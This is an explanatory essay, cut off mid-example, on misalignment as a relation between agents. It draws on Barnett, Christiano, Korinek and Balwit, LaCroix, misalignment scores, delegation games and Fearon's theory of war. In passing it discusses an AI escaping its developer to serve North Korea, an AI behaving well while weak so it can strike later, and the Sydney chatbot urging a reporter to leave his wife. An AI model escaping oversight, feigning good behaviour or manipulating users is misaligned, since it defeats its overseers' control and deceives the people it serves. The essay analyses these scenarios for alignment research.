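# Misalignment between agents, and conflict among AI systems and humans

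## What the question is and the terms it needs

In writing on AI safety, misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. In this sense it is a fault in one system, and the remedy is to build the system better. Less commonly, misalignment means a difference in values between two parties, which can be AI systems, people or governments. A world with many capable AI systems would contain many such differences, both among the AI systems and between them and people. How many would lead to fighting, and between whom, is an open question.

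Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, argued for the relational sense in a comment thread on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter had imagined a powerful AI escaping from its developer's server and siding with North Korea, and considered this a technical failure because the developer presumably did not want the AI to leave. Barnett asked how one could tell whether the problem was technical or political. He said that an AI that serves North Korea is aligned with North Korea, and that an AI loyal to the United States presents much the same problem for North Korea. The commenter agreed that political means might also resolve the problem, and explained that the scenario was about AI systems that could speed up research by large factors and ran autonomously but were legally under the laboratory's control.

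Barnett made three claims in the exchange. First, an agent is misaligned with another agent when their values differ, so an AI can be misaligned with some people and not with others. Second, wars come mostly from the breakdown of the institutions that normally keep the peace, rather than from misalignment. Third, future conflicts are no more likely to be between AIs and humans than between sides that each include both.

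He granted that wars would probably not occur if everyone had the same values, except through misunderstandings and disagreements about facts. He expected AI systems to have their own conflicts, with humans divided among the sides, rather than simply join existing human conflicts. The other commenter thought the crux was whether human groups would act together like a cartel or ally with different groups of AI systems, and that existing human conflicts made a complete cartel much less likely.

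In other comments, Barnett puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent this century and around 1 per cent over the next five years. He thinks the main danger is that AI speeds up technology in general and so makes the world more dangerous. He doubts that a single AI will soon get far ahead of everyone else and become all-powerful.

### Agents, values and alignment

An agent is anything that reliably acts as if it pursues goals, whether or not it experiences anything. People, firms, states, and AI systems that plan and carry out tasks all qualify. Much software does not, such as a program that turns speech into text. A group of agents is not necessarily a single larger agent. A firm comes close because it has a common budget and chain of command. The human species is a harder case. It dominates the other animals, but Barnett doubts that "unified agent" describes it well.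 Speaking of a war between "the humans" and "the AIs" treats each group as a single agent.

An agent's values are what its choices reliably promote, judged by its conduct across many situations. An agent can understand a goal without having it. For example, a clerk who knows the expenses policy by heart may still pad every claim. Barnett makes the same distinction between a machine that merely understands a command and one that carries it out as intended. He also separates what an AI is trying to do from what constrains it. Google often censors certain topics but still usually delivers the results the user wants, and he describes ChatGPT similarly, as a user's assistant that works within social limits. Law and custom can therefore change what an agent does without changing its values.

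In its most common technical sense, alignment means intent alignment, where an AI is trying to do what a particular person or group wants it to do. Relational misalignment is a difference in values between two named agents. An AI can be intent-aligned with one person and relationally misaligned with another, just as a divorce lawyer may serve her client faultlessly and therefore work against the other spouse. AI systems are likely to be in this position often. In their research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expect machine agents to act on behalf of particular humans while their actions affect others.

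Agents with similar tastes may not share values. Two sisters who both love their late mother's house have the same taste, but their aims conflict if each wants to live there alone. Two agents are fully aligned with each other in the relational sense only if they favour the same outcomes, including who gets what. Most people get along even though hardly any two of them are fully aligned in this sense.

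### Conflict, anarchy and lawful systems

Conflict here means agents using up resources to try to take from, disable or destroy one another. Burglary, sabotage and war count, but arguments and ordinary competition do not. A shop that draws customers away from its neighbour with lower prices harms the neighbour without attacking it. Barnett wrote of both wars and conflicts, and the wider term is more useful for AI systems because they could do each other considerable damage without anything resembling a war.

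Under anarchy, agents seize and defend resources with no enforcer above them. Unlicensed street sellers are in this position on a small scale. A seller keeps a good corner for as long as he can keep rivals off it, and he can hardly complain to the police if somebody takes it, because his own trade is illegal. The street can still be orderly. The same people may stand on the same corners for years, each with a fair idea of how hard it would be to move the others.

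In a lawful system, somebody enforces shared rules well enough that most agents gain by keeping them. For example, two bakeries on the same square compete for customers and staff, and each would like the other to close. If they have a serious dispute over the right to a name, they go to court, and the loser changes its name. Their interests are opposed, but neither hires guards to protect itself from the other.

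Many real arrangements fall between the street and the square. Dafoe and colleagues count both informal norms and formal legal systems as institutions that help agents cooperate. The sellers may have a custom that whoever has held a corner longest keeps it, and may shun anyone who breaks it. If being shunned hurts a seller enough, the custom partly serves the purpose of a court by deterring sellers from taking each other's corners.

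### How to read a payoff table

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest tool is a table that lists each player's options and how much each player gets from every combination.

Suppose Ana and Bea are neighbours, each with ten sacks of apples in an unlocked barn and no police within a day's ride. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to raid the other's barn tonight. A raid takes five sacks, but two spoil on the way, so the raider gets home with three. For now, each woman cares only about how many sacks she has in the morning.

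| | Bea stays home | Bea raids |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays home | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| Ana raids | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

Ana chooses the row and Bea chooses the column. The first number in each cell is how many sacks Ana ends up with, and the second is how many Bea does. If Ana raids while Bea stays home (bottom left), Ana ends up with thirteen sacks and Bea with five.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. To find one, we check each cell to see whether either player would do better by changing her choice alone. At top left, each has ten sacks, but Ana could have had thirteen by raiding, so that cell fails. At bottom left, Bea has five and could have had eight by raiding as well. The top right cell fails for the same reason, with the names exchanged. The bottom right, where both raid, is the only equilibrium in the table,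 because either woman would drop from eight sacks to five if she stayed home instead. It is a poor one, since both women finish with less than they started with and four sacks of apples are left to rot on the road.

This pattern is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Two features define it. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does (thirteen beats ten, and eight beats five), yet both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack (ten beats eight). The bad result can follow even if neither woman is cruel or confused. A promise from Ana would not help much, because it would not change the numbers.

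Something else in the situation has to change, such as the women's values or the rules. If Ana and Bea each cared equally about the apples in both barns, each would look at the total, which is twenty sacks when both stay home, eighteen after one raid and sixteen after two. Staying home would then be the better choice whatever the other did. Alternatively, both women could stay as selfish as before but face a court that always catches raiders and fines them four sacks. A lone raider would then end up with nine sacks instead of thirteen, which is worse than the ten she would have had by staying home. If both raided, each would end up with four, and either would have done better to stay home and be left with five. Peace becomes the equilibrium even though the women's values haven't changed, but this depends on the size and certainty of the penalty. A raid brings in three sacks, so a fine of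 two would not deter anybody, and a court that caught only half the raiders would need a fine of more than six to deter someone who decides by the average outcome.

The disagreement over whether wars come from differing values or from failed institutions is partly about how to describe such a case. Either change would have saved the apples, so the absence of either could be called the cause of the raids. The example is also greatly simplified, since it covers only one night. If the neighbours expected to face each other every autumn, fear of revenge the next year might restrain them even without a court.

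Other situations produce different tables. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, they can both keep left or both keep right. These equilibria are about equally good, so the drivers need only a convention to choose between them. In chess, whatever one player wins the other loses, so there is nothing to negotiate. Ana and Bea are between these extremes, in what Dafoe and colleagues call a mixed-motive situation, where the players share some interests and not others. Dafoe and colleagues single out these situations as the ones where trust, deception and commitment become problems.

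A table also specifies the players before anyone fills in the numbers. A well-known argument compares advanced AI to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. Barnett objects that the comparison makes unstated assumptions. He asks why the contest should be zero-sum, and what would justify treating all humans as one player and all advanced AI systems as another. If those are the only two players, the only conflict the table can show is between AI and humanity. A larger table, with several groups of people and several AI systems, allows for alliances that include both people and AI systems, though it does not establish that they would form.

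### What each kind of evidence can show

The AI systems in question would act with great independence and hold their own resources. Most of them do not exist yet, so every claim about them rests on indirect evidence, and different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

Conceptual argument can show what follows from a definition, or which assumption a conclusion depends on. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, for instance, one participant imagines a single well-coordinated human agent who is very powerful and cares nothing for anyone else's freedom or welfare. Such an agent would plausibly try to take control of humanity. If the agent is less coordinated or not totally indifferent, the participant adds, the outcome becomes hard to predict. This helps people see which facts to look for, but it doesn't show how often powerful agents will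 be coordinated or indifferent.

Formal models make assumptions explicit and work out their consequences, as the table did for the apples. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article on legal rights for AI systems, uses a formal model to argue that such rights would favour a peaceful equilibrium with humans, because the gains from trade far exceed those from war. One reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own all the property. This challenges the model's assumption that AI systems would continue to have reasons to trade with people. If that assumption is false, the conclusion may not hold even if the reasoning is valid.

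The advantage of evidence from people is that they are real agents with differing values, and they have left a long record under both anarchy and law. Experimenters can also put volunteers into games like Ana and Bea's and count their choices. Barnett observes from the historical record that no single unified agent has ever won control over everything, even as technology advanced, and he expects that to continue. How far such inferences apply to AI systems depends on whether those systems resemble people in the respects that produced the pattern. Unlike a person, an AI system may be able to make a thousand copies of itself.

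Tests of current AI agents are more directly relevant. Researchers can run the same scenario hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which historians can't do with wars. Incidents outside the laboratory are messier, but nobody staged them. With both kinds of evidence, it is hard to infer how stronger systems will behave from how current ones do. Barnett took the readiness of GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to follow instructions as a sign that safe general AI might be easier to build than people had feared. The standard reply goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned of an AI that behaves well while it is weak so that it can strike once it is strong. A weak system would behave well whether it was safe or planning to strike later. Barnett answered that language models were plainly not following any such long-term plan, though he accepted that what works for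 GPT-4 may not work for a far more capable successor.

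## Whether misalignment belongs to one agent or to a pair of agents

Most writing on AI safety treats misalignment as a defect in one agent, but Barnett uses the term for a relation between two agents. The first two rows of the table below cover his two cases, an AI that serves North Korea and one that serves the United States. The third row covers an AI whose training went so wrong that it pursues an aim neither government has.

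| | With the United States | With North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| AI that serves the United States | aligned | misaligned |
| AI that serves North Korea | misaligned | aligned |
| AI that pursues an aim of its own | misaligned | misaligned |

Barnett regards the first two rows as mostly the same problem with the countries swapped. One can agree with him and still think it would be far worse for one government than the other to have such a system, because the definition only specifies who is misaligned with whom.

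### Aligned with whom

Intent alignment, the usual alternative, is also a relation between two parties. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines it as a relation between an AI and its operator. Unlike Barnett's relation, it runs in one direction. An assistant can try to do what her employer wants even if he doesn't try to do anything for her, but if Ana's values differ from Bea's, then Bea's also differ from Ana's.

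Intent alignment also depends on an agent's motives and not on its skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to the shop for apples because she thinks her employer likes them, when he prefers oranges. She is still aligned with him, because she is trying to get him what he wants. Knowing him better would make her more useful but no more aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what counts as a machine's motive, and he thinks it is a mistake to infer the motive from the objective used in training. Evolution optimised people for reproduction, yet people do not aim to reproduce as much as possible. He finds "what H wants", where H is the operator, even more problematic than "trying".

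The operator can also change in the middle of an explanation. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano first describes an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what "you" want, then a few sentences later as one that is trying to do what "we" want. His typical bad case is an AI working at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. The change causes no problem in that example, since almost nobody wants the paperclips, but it matters when people disagree. An AI that faithfully helps a general win a civil war is doing what he wants, but the people on the other side would hardly call it aligned.

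Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that several well-known definitions of alignment refer to "our" values or what "we" want without specifying whether that means the operator, some representative group or all of humanity. They read Christiano's 2018 definition as mainly about the operator. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system's goals fit those of its operator regardless of how it affects other people, from social alignment, in which its goals fit the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects.

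Alignment with an AI's operator differs from social alignment mostly because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them. Surveillance software may do exactly what the firm running it wants while harming the people it watches. Social alignment does not require eliminating all such effects. An AI that creates a great deal of value but displaces some workers may still be worth having if society would choose that tradeoff.

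The "society" in social alignment can also be as small as one company, so a claim that a system is socially aligned needs to specify the group. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations whose AI systems compete for the same market. Each system may serve its own company's workers, shareholders and suppliers, and so be socially aligned within that company while working against the other. Alignment with "human values" extends the same idea to the whole species.

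Barnett also distinguishes between an AI that does what a person wants because it shares the person's values and one that does so because it gets something in return. He imagines an AI that cares only about paperclips and takes a job under a contract. The employer gets the work, the AI spends its wages on paperclips, and both are better off although they want different things. While the job lasts, this AI could count as intent-aligned with its employer, since it is trying to do what the employer wants, but it is still misaligned with the employer in the relational sense.

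How hard alignment looks depends a good deal on whether one thinks an AI must share our values or only be a good employee. If it must share our values, small errors are alarming, because a very capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal to the extreme might do enormous damage. If it only has to be a good employee, it is enough that both sides gain from the arrangement. Barnett suspects that this difference accounts for much of the disagreement about the difficulty of alignment. He is optimistic, and thinks that agents of very different intelligence can still strike bargains if they live under the same law. The obvious worry is that an employee's loyalty depends on the terms, so an AI employee might leave for a better offer, which an AI that shared its employer's values would have no reason to do.

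### An AI that changes sides

Barnett's exchange began with a good test of these definitions, a case in which an AI escapes from its developer and goes to work for North Korea. The other person called this a technical failure, and Barnett asked how anyone could distinguish that from a political problem.

The definitions agree that after the escape, the AI is not trying to do what the developer wants and is working for a government the developer opposes. They don't cover how this came about, and the story fits several histories. Training may have unintentionally made the AI favor the North Korean government. An employee who secretly sympathized with that government may have told the AI to escape, in which case it did what the person operating it wanted. Or the AI may want something of its own, such as more computing power, and have found a government willing to supply it. In that last case,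 the AI shares neither the developer's values nor the government's, so it belongs in the third row of the table even though it is working for North Korea.

The two cases call for different remedies. Better training might have prevented the fondness, and tighter control over who can give the AI orders might have stopped the employee. The interlocutor suggested that resolving all human conflicts could also solve or mitigate the problem, because the AI would have no group to ally with. That would probably stop the employee, who would no longer have a cause to serve. But an AI with its own aim would still have that aim, even without a group to take refuge with.

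Two examples from Korinek and Balwit partly answer Barnett's question. In both, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network and tells it to maximise users' engagement. It does so, and political polarisation rises. In one version, Mark finds out and carries on. Korinek and Balwit count this as a failure of social alignment, because the system did what he asked at other people's expense. In the other, he is dismayed by the polarisation, a side effect of giving the system too narrow a goal. They count this as a failure of direct alignment. The software and its effect on politics could be the same in both versions, with the only difference being what Mark wants.

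By the same reasoning, the escape is a technical failure if the developer wanted the AI to stay and the AI's training or confinement did not achieve that. It can also be a political problem, because a rival government wanted to receive the AI. In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace makes a related point about the habit of sorting AI disasters into misuse, misalignment and accident. She imagines a man called Bob who is thinking of buying an AI that plans business strategy and will determine whether his firm thrives or struggles. He suspects that if this continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years, and he probably buys it anyway. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses going.

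Bob's choice sounds like misuse because he knew roughly what he was choosing, but the strange values that won were the AI systems' own, which sounds like misalignment. The makers or legislators who left the decision to people like Bob may also have done so by accident. Grace thinks the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the AI's values, so it makes little sense to trace it to only one of them. The escape is similar if the AI would not have left without somewhere to go. Still, a developer can change its own training and security but can do very little about North Korea, so the interlocutor's description is more useful to the developer, even if it is an incomplete account of the conflict.

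### Objections to the relational definition

The third row of the table is the most difficult for Barnett. His definition can describe an AI that serves nobody as misaligned with everyone, which makes it look like an extreme case of the ordinary situation, where an AI serves some people and not others. But a government that an AI serves has reason to protect it. If the AI serves nobody, every government has some reason to want it stopped, and so do the people who built it. This is not the same problem in reverse, because the arrangement works for nobody.

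In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) keeps this case separate while agreeing that alignment is always relative to somebody. He borrows from economics the idea of a principal who delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can then arise because the system's formal objective does not match what the principal wants, because the principal cannot see or check what the system is doing, or because several principals want different things. LaCroix calls these the axes of objectives, information and principals. Improvement along one axis does not guarantee improvement along another, although in practice they affect each other.

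His example is software that predicts where crime will happen so that police can be sent there. The stated purpose is to reduce crime, but future crime cannot be observed, so developers train the software on arrest records. Those records measure police activity better than they measure crime. Districts that were heavily policed in the past have more arrests, so the software predicts more crime there and they get still more police. This is a failure along the objectives axis, and even a police chief who wanted only to reduce crime should regret it. A disagreement between the chief and the residents over what the police are for would be along the principals axis, and better data would not settle it.

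An AI that serves nobody has gone wrong along the axis of objectives, information or both. LaCroix adds a reason to give such failures special attention in machines. A human employee arrives with her own values, whereas an AI, in his view, has none until somebody gives it an objective, and misalignment arises because nobody can specify an objective completely. A trained system may not be this blank, but its makers still have an influence over its values that they will never have over those of a foreign government. It makes sense to keep a term for failing to use that influence well, and intent alignment already provides one. The objection is a good reason to use both definitions, but it does not show that the relational one is mistaken.

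Another objection is that the relational definition makes everyone misaligned with someone. A vegetarian is misaligned with a butcher, and any useful AI will displease somebody. If the word applies to everything, warning people about misaligned AI gives them no information. One reader similarly argued to Barnett that if "aligned" means sharing all our values down to the smallest detail, then all humans are misaligned with each other. The reader instead proposed a scale that runs from perfect alignment down to two much weaker standards, an AI that won't kill anyone and an AI that at least won't cause human extinction.

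LaCroix similarly thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it. This keeps the word usable by making alignment a matter of degree, though someone then has to specify how to measure it. Whether a disagreement leads to conflict also depends on what it is about. A vegetarian and a butcher may disagree very strongly about meat without endangering each other, while two brothers who agree about everything except who inherits the farm may end up in a fight.

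The remaining objection is that the parties may not have values definite enough to align with. This is most familiar as an objection to "human values". LaCroix argues that if human values are those everyone agrees on, there are effectively none, since people value conflicting things. People can agree on justice or fairness, but only because these ideas are too vague to guide a machine.

The Marquis de Condorcet also noticed a mathematical difficulty in the eighteenth century. Suppose three villagers are deciding what to do with a field. The first ranks an orchard first, then a school, then a football pitch. The second prefers the school, then the pitch, then the orchard, and the third prefers the pitch, then the orchard, then the school. By two votes to one, the village prefers the orchard to the school, the school to the pitch, and the pitch to the orchard. An AI told to do what the village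 wants has no right option to choose, since a majority would prefer something else to whatever it picks. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under some conditions that look mild, every method of combining individual rankings can run into this kind of trouble unless one person dictates the result.

Korinek and Balwit reply that a group can have some preferences without having a complete set. All three villagers may prefer any of their plans to letting a factory dump waste in the field. An AI that lets the factory in then goes against the village, even though the villagers don't agree on whether it should plant trees or build a school. Korinek and Balwit call an AI socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings that people generally agree on. They set the standard somewhat below unanimity, so a society can prefer saving lives despite a few dissenters. This reply is reasonable, but it gives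 the AI less guidance the more people disagree. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, and they leave the unresolved choices to governance.

This is less of a problem for Barnett's definition than for alignment with "human values", because his definition never required humanity to be one of the parties. It does require individuals to have values, and *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post that also treats alignment as a relation, raises doubts about whether they do. In its simple model, a person consists of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns those goals into action. An AI could align with what the procedure produces or with what the parts want, and the two can differ.

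Suppose you ask an assistant to make you more productive at work. It could do this by making you care less about your friends, your family and art, which would fulfil the request but neglect most of the person who made it. Or suppose you ask for a nice holiday destination for you and your partner. After a long study of your character, the assistant concludes that deep down you want to separate, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. In this case it has attended to the different parts of you but overruled the decision you actually made.

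The post also discusses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people took this as a clear case of a misaligned AI. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a memorable story, which the chatbot gave him. Microsoft wanted its chatbot to be engaging and inoffensive, and part of the company may have welcomed the attention. The reporter and the company wanted so many different things that almost any behaviour would count as aligned with one of their wishes.

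Two agents can be misaligned without either having a complete and consistent set of values. If a person's choices waver between career and family, there may be no answer to whether an AI shares her values on that. But she may consistently want nobody to empty her bank account, and an AI that wants to empty it is misaligned with her. Misalignment therefore has to be judged on particular matters, and on some of them there will be no answer to whether two agents are misaligned.

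### A score for a whole group

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, turned the relational idea into a number. They adapted an earlier model of controversy among people, so that the population can include humans, AI systems or both. Their measure has four ingredients:

- Problem areas are the separate matters over which agents may agree or disagree, such as food shopping or road safety.
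- Each agent holds at most one goal in each area. An agent with no goal there conflicts with nobody.
- Each pair of goals has a conflict probability between 0 and 1, where 0 means the goals are fully compatible and 1 means they exclude each other.
- Each agent gives each area a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it cares.

To find the score for one area, pick two different agents at random and ask how likely their goals are to conflict. If everyone cares fully and all the goals exclude each other, this is simply the chance that the two hold different goals. Take ten agents, six of whom want to dam a river and four of whom want to leave it alone. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one agent and then another. In 6 × 4 = 24 of them a supporter comes first and an opponent second, and in another 24 it is the other way round. The score is

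2 × 6 × 4 / (10 × 9) = 48/90 = 0.53.

Other ways to divide the same ten agents give the following scores.

| Supporters and opponents | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.20 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.53 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.56 |

The last two rows conflict with a statement in the paper. Kierans and colleagues give (k − 1)/k as the upper end of the range for k goals, which is 0.5 for two goals, and say that the score never reaches it. But the formula in their appendix gives a higher maximum of N(k − 1)/(k(N − 1)) for N agents spread evenly over k goals. With ten agents and two goals, this is 10/18, or 0.56.

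The maximum exceeds 0.5 because an agent is never paired with itself. In an even split of ten, each agent faces nine others, five of whom disagree with it. Excluding the agent itself matters less as the group grows, and the maximum falls to 0.505 for a hundred agents and 0.5005 for a thousand. It approaches 0.5 from above, so 0.5 is a limit and not the upper bound given in the appendix. The error is harmless in a large population but serious for two agents with incompatible goals, whose score is 1, because Barnett's definition starts from such pairs.

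For each pair of agents, Kierans and colleagues multiply the conflict probability by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, which is the square root of their product. If the six supporters of the dam care fully, with a weight of 1, and the four opponents have a weight of 0.25, each opposed pair counts for half, because the square root of 1 × 0.25 is 0.5. The score drops from 0.53 to 0.27, and it would drop to zero if the opponents did not care at all. With several problem areas, the overall score is the average over the areas.

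Because each area is scored separately, the same agents can be aligned in one and conflict in another. One of the paper's two case studies involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. When the customer orders groceries, she wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit and the system aims for a large total at checkout. These goals mostly fit together, so Kierans and colleagues set every conflict at 0.1, which gives a misalignment score of 0.09. Late at night, the system steers her towards holiday decorations on clearance while she is trying to avoid impulse buying. Her conflict with the system is now 0.9, and there are smaller conflicts between her and the retailer and between the retailer and the system. The score for household goods is 0.42, and the average of the two areas is 0.26. Asking only whether the system is aligned with the customer would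 miss the difference between the two areas and the conflicts involving the retailer. The inputs are the modellers' estimates, and different estimates would have given different scores.

Kierans and colleagues also simulated randomly generated populations. When they gave each agent one of three mutually exclusive goals at random, the misalignment score varied widely in small groups and settled near a stable value in larger ones. That value did not depend on the number of problem areas, since averaging similar areas leaves the score about the same. The score rose with the number of goals, approaching 0.75 with four. It was highest when the agents were evenly divided among the goals and fell as one goal came to dominate. With several areas, the score depended on the average level of conflict across them. Nearly all of these results follow from the formula, so the simulations confirm that the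 measure behaves as intended but are not evidence about how real agents behave.

In the second case study, a self-driving car unexpectedly meets a pedestrian and must avoid a collision. The scenario comes from the driving simulator CARLA and has eight problem areas, including collisions with pedestrians, collisions with other vehicles, red lights and speed. Both the car and the pedestrian want to avoid all the bad events, but Kierans and colleagues assume that they may conflict over how to do so. The car's weights for the problem areas come from the simulator's penalties, while the pedestrian's are the researchers' estimates. The weights for hitting a pedestrian are 0.50 for the car and 0.99 for the pedestrian. For keeping an appropriate speed, they are 0.30 and 0.01.

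The paper then simulates 1,000 agents in varying proportions of cars and pedestrians. Misalignment is greatest when the two are equally numerous, but it stays low at almost every setting, even if their goals conflict completely. With these weights, an even split scores about 0.11 overall. Collisions with pedestrians alone score 0.35, but the other seven areas, which matter little to the pedestrian, lower the average. This is a drawback, because adding enough minor traffic rules to the list would bring the overall score close to zero without making anyone safer.

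### What the score leaves out

Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores power and hierarchy. This omission matters a great deal in the cases that worry people most. If one AI opposes nine people who all want the same thing, the score is 0.20, less than half that of the village divided six to four over a dam, and it stays at 0.20 even if the AI controls an army. If one AI opposes eight billion people who agree with each other, the score is practically zero, because two agents picked at random will almost certainly both be human.

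The score can also rise when nobody's aims have changed. If the single AI makes eight copies of itself, each side has nine agents and the score rises from 0.20 to 0.53. Powerful agents could be given more weight. Kierans and colleagues mention that future work could scale up parts of the population, but they advise against it because they want the measure to help align AI more fairly. Equal weighting is sensible for deciding whose wishes an AI should respect, but it omits differences in power, which are essential for predicting who could harm whom.

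The model also leaves out beliefs and institutions. Suppose two villages each have six people for the dam and four against, all of whom care equally. One village holds a vote, and the losers complain but don't fight. The other has no accepted way to decide, each side has heard that the other is buying guns, and they start shooting. Both villages score 0.53. The model doesn't account for goals that help each other either. The paperclip AI and its employer want different things, which raises their score, but the score doesn't reflect what they gain from working together. The size of the differences in values therefore doesn't determine whether they lead to fighting.

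### Separating alignment from capability

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models a game in which each human principal hands over all decisions to one machine agent, and the machines then interact with each other. Each combination of the machines' actions has two sets of payoffs, one reflecting what the machines want and the other what the humans want. Things can go wrong between a human and her machine, which the paper calls a problem of control, or among the machines, which it calls a problem of cooperation. Either problem can come from differing preferences or from lack of ability.

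This gives four measures, all between 0 and 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely a machine's preferences match those of its own principal.
- Individual capability is how much of what a machine could have got, given what the others did, it actually gets.
- Collective alignment is how closely the machines' preferences match one another.
- Collective capability is how well the machines avoid the losses that come from each looking after itself.

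Individual alignment can be calculated from preferences instead of guessed by a modeller. The same preferences can be written with large numbers or small ones, so one first rescales both sets of payoffs to have an average of zero and a size of one. The score is then 1 minus half the distance between them. Identical preferences are at distance 0 and score 1, while exactly opposite ones are at distance 2 and score 0. Any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so a very capable group of machines may be badly aligned, and a well-aligned group may not be very capable.

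The running example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between the autobahn and a road along the beach. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces that value for each car by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beach road.

| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
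| First car takes beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so they meet there and get 3 each. The highest average they could reach is 4, with one car on each road, and if they took turns, both would gain in the long run. Ideally each would get 6, but they can't both have the autobahn to themselves. Going from 3 to 4 takes collective capability, which could be an agreement, a norm or a toll. No amount of capability can close the gap between 4 and 6, which exists only because they want incompatible things.

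On this account, the village that votes differs from the village that shoots in collective capability, and the two can have the same collective alignment. Separating capability from alignment is an advantage over a single score. But Sourbut and colleagues deliberately leave open how the agents cooperate, and measure collective capability by how well the agents end up doing. The measure would show that the first village is at peace, but explaining why would require another theory.

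Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the result can be terrible for the principals even when both machines are competent and intent alignment is complete on both sides. If Ana and Bea each sent a perfectly loyal and rational machine to decide whether to raid the other's barn, both machines would raid. Some games of this sort have a single equilibrium, in which the principals lose almost everything at stake.

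Two agents can both do badly even when they want almost the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number in dollars, and whoever named the higher one pays 2 dollars to the other. If both name 100, each gets 100. But naming 99 against 100 brings in 101, so each is tempted to go one lower. The same applies at 99, at 98 and all the way down, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Both agents would much rather the lower number were high, and they disagree only about who gets the 2-dollar payment. As the top number increases, their preferences become even more alike, and the share of the possible gains they lose at equilibrium approaches 100 percent.

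This assumes that the agents follow the reasoning to the end and cannot make a binding agreement to name 100. Under those conditions, a high degree of alignment does not guarantee a good result, and neither the size of a difference in values nor a population's misalignment score is enough to predict how much worse that difference will make the result.

Even if each human perfectly controls their own machine and the machines cooperate perfectly, the humans may not get the best total payoff. If one machine's payoffs are on a much larger scale than the other's, machines that maximise their joint total will favour that machine's principal. The outcome will be efficient, meaning neither human could do better without the other doing worse, but it may be lopsided. Somebody still has to decide how much each person's interests count, even when both machines are loyal.

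Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on random games with about ten outcomes each, changing one of the four measures at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The humans' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. They also found alignment easier to estimate from limited observations, because judging an agent's capability requires knowing what it could have done instead. Because the games were random tables of numbers, the results don't show how much alignment matters compared with capability among real AI systems.

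The model does not yet cover the AI that escapes to North Korea. In the model, every machine has one principal, who takes no action after delegating. The escaped AI changes principals mid-game, and both governments can respond. Sourbut and colleagues list games in which principals also act, and games in which agents and principals do not match one to one, as possible extensions.

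## Why agents with different values fight or settle

A difference in values gives two agents something to fight about, but fighting destroys part of what they both want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. A war ends with some division of whatever the two sides fought over. They could have agreed on the same division at the start, without losing soldiers, buildings and money.

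Fearon finds that several popular explanations for war don't show why states fail to reach a peaceful deal that both would prefer. One is that nobody exists to stop states from attacking, and another is that each side expects to gain more from war than it will lose. Both can be true even when such a deal is possible. He sets aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, although he thinks the second kind matters a great deal in practice.

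### A split that both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 10 and B's by 15, whoever wins, and each side cares only about its own average payoff.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings from fighting | 60 | 40 |
| Cost of fighting | 10 | 15 |
| Value of fighting | 50 | 25 |

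A gains from any peaceful share above 50, and B from any share above 25. Every split that gives A between 50 and 75 is therefore better for both than war. This bargaining range is 25 points wide, which equals the combined loss that A and B avoid by not fighting.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a guaranteed half of the prize. And the prize must be divisible, or the sides must be able to compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. The sides don't have to share any values, and in this example neither cares what the other gets.

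The settlement may still leave the weaker side with very little. If A would win with probability 0.99 and fighting reduced its payoff by only 1, A would accept nothing below 98 out of 100. A peaceful split would still be possible, but B would get at most 2.

### When the two sides expect different results

Now suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and B expects 60 − 15 = 45. Together they demand at least 115 from a prize of 100, so no split can satisfy both.

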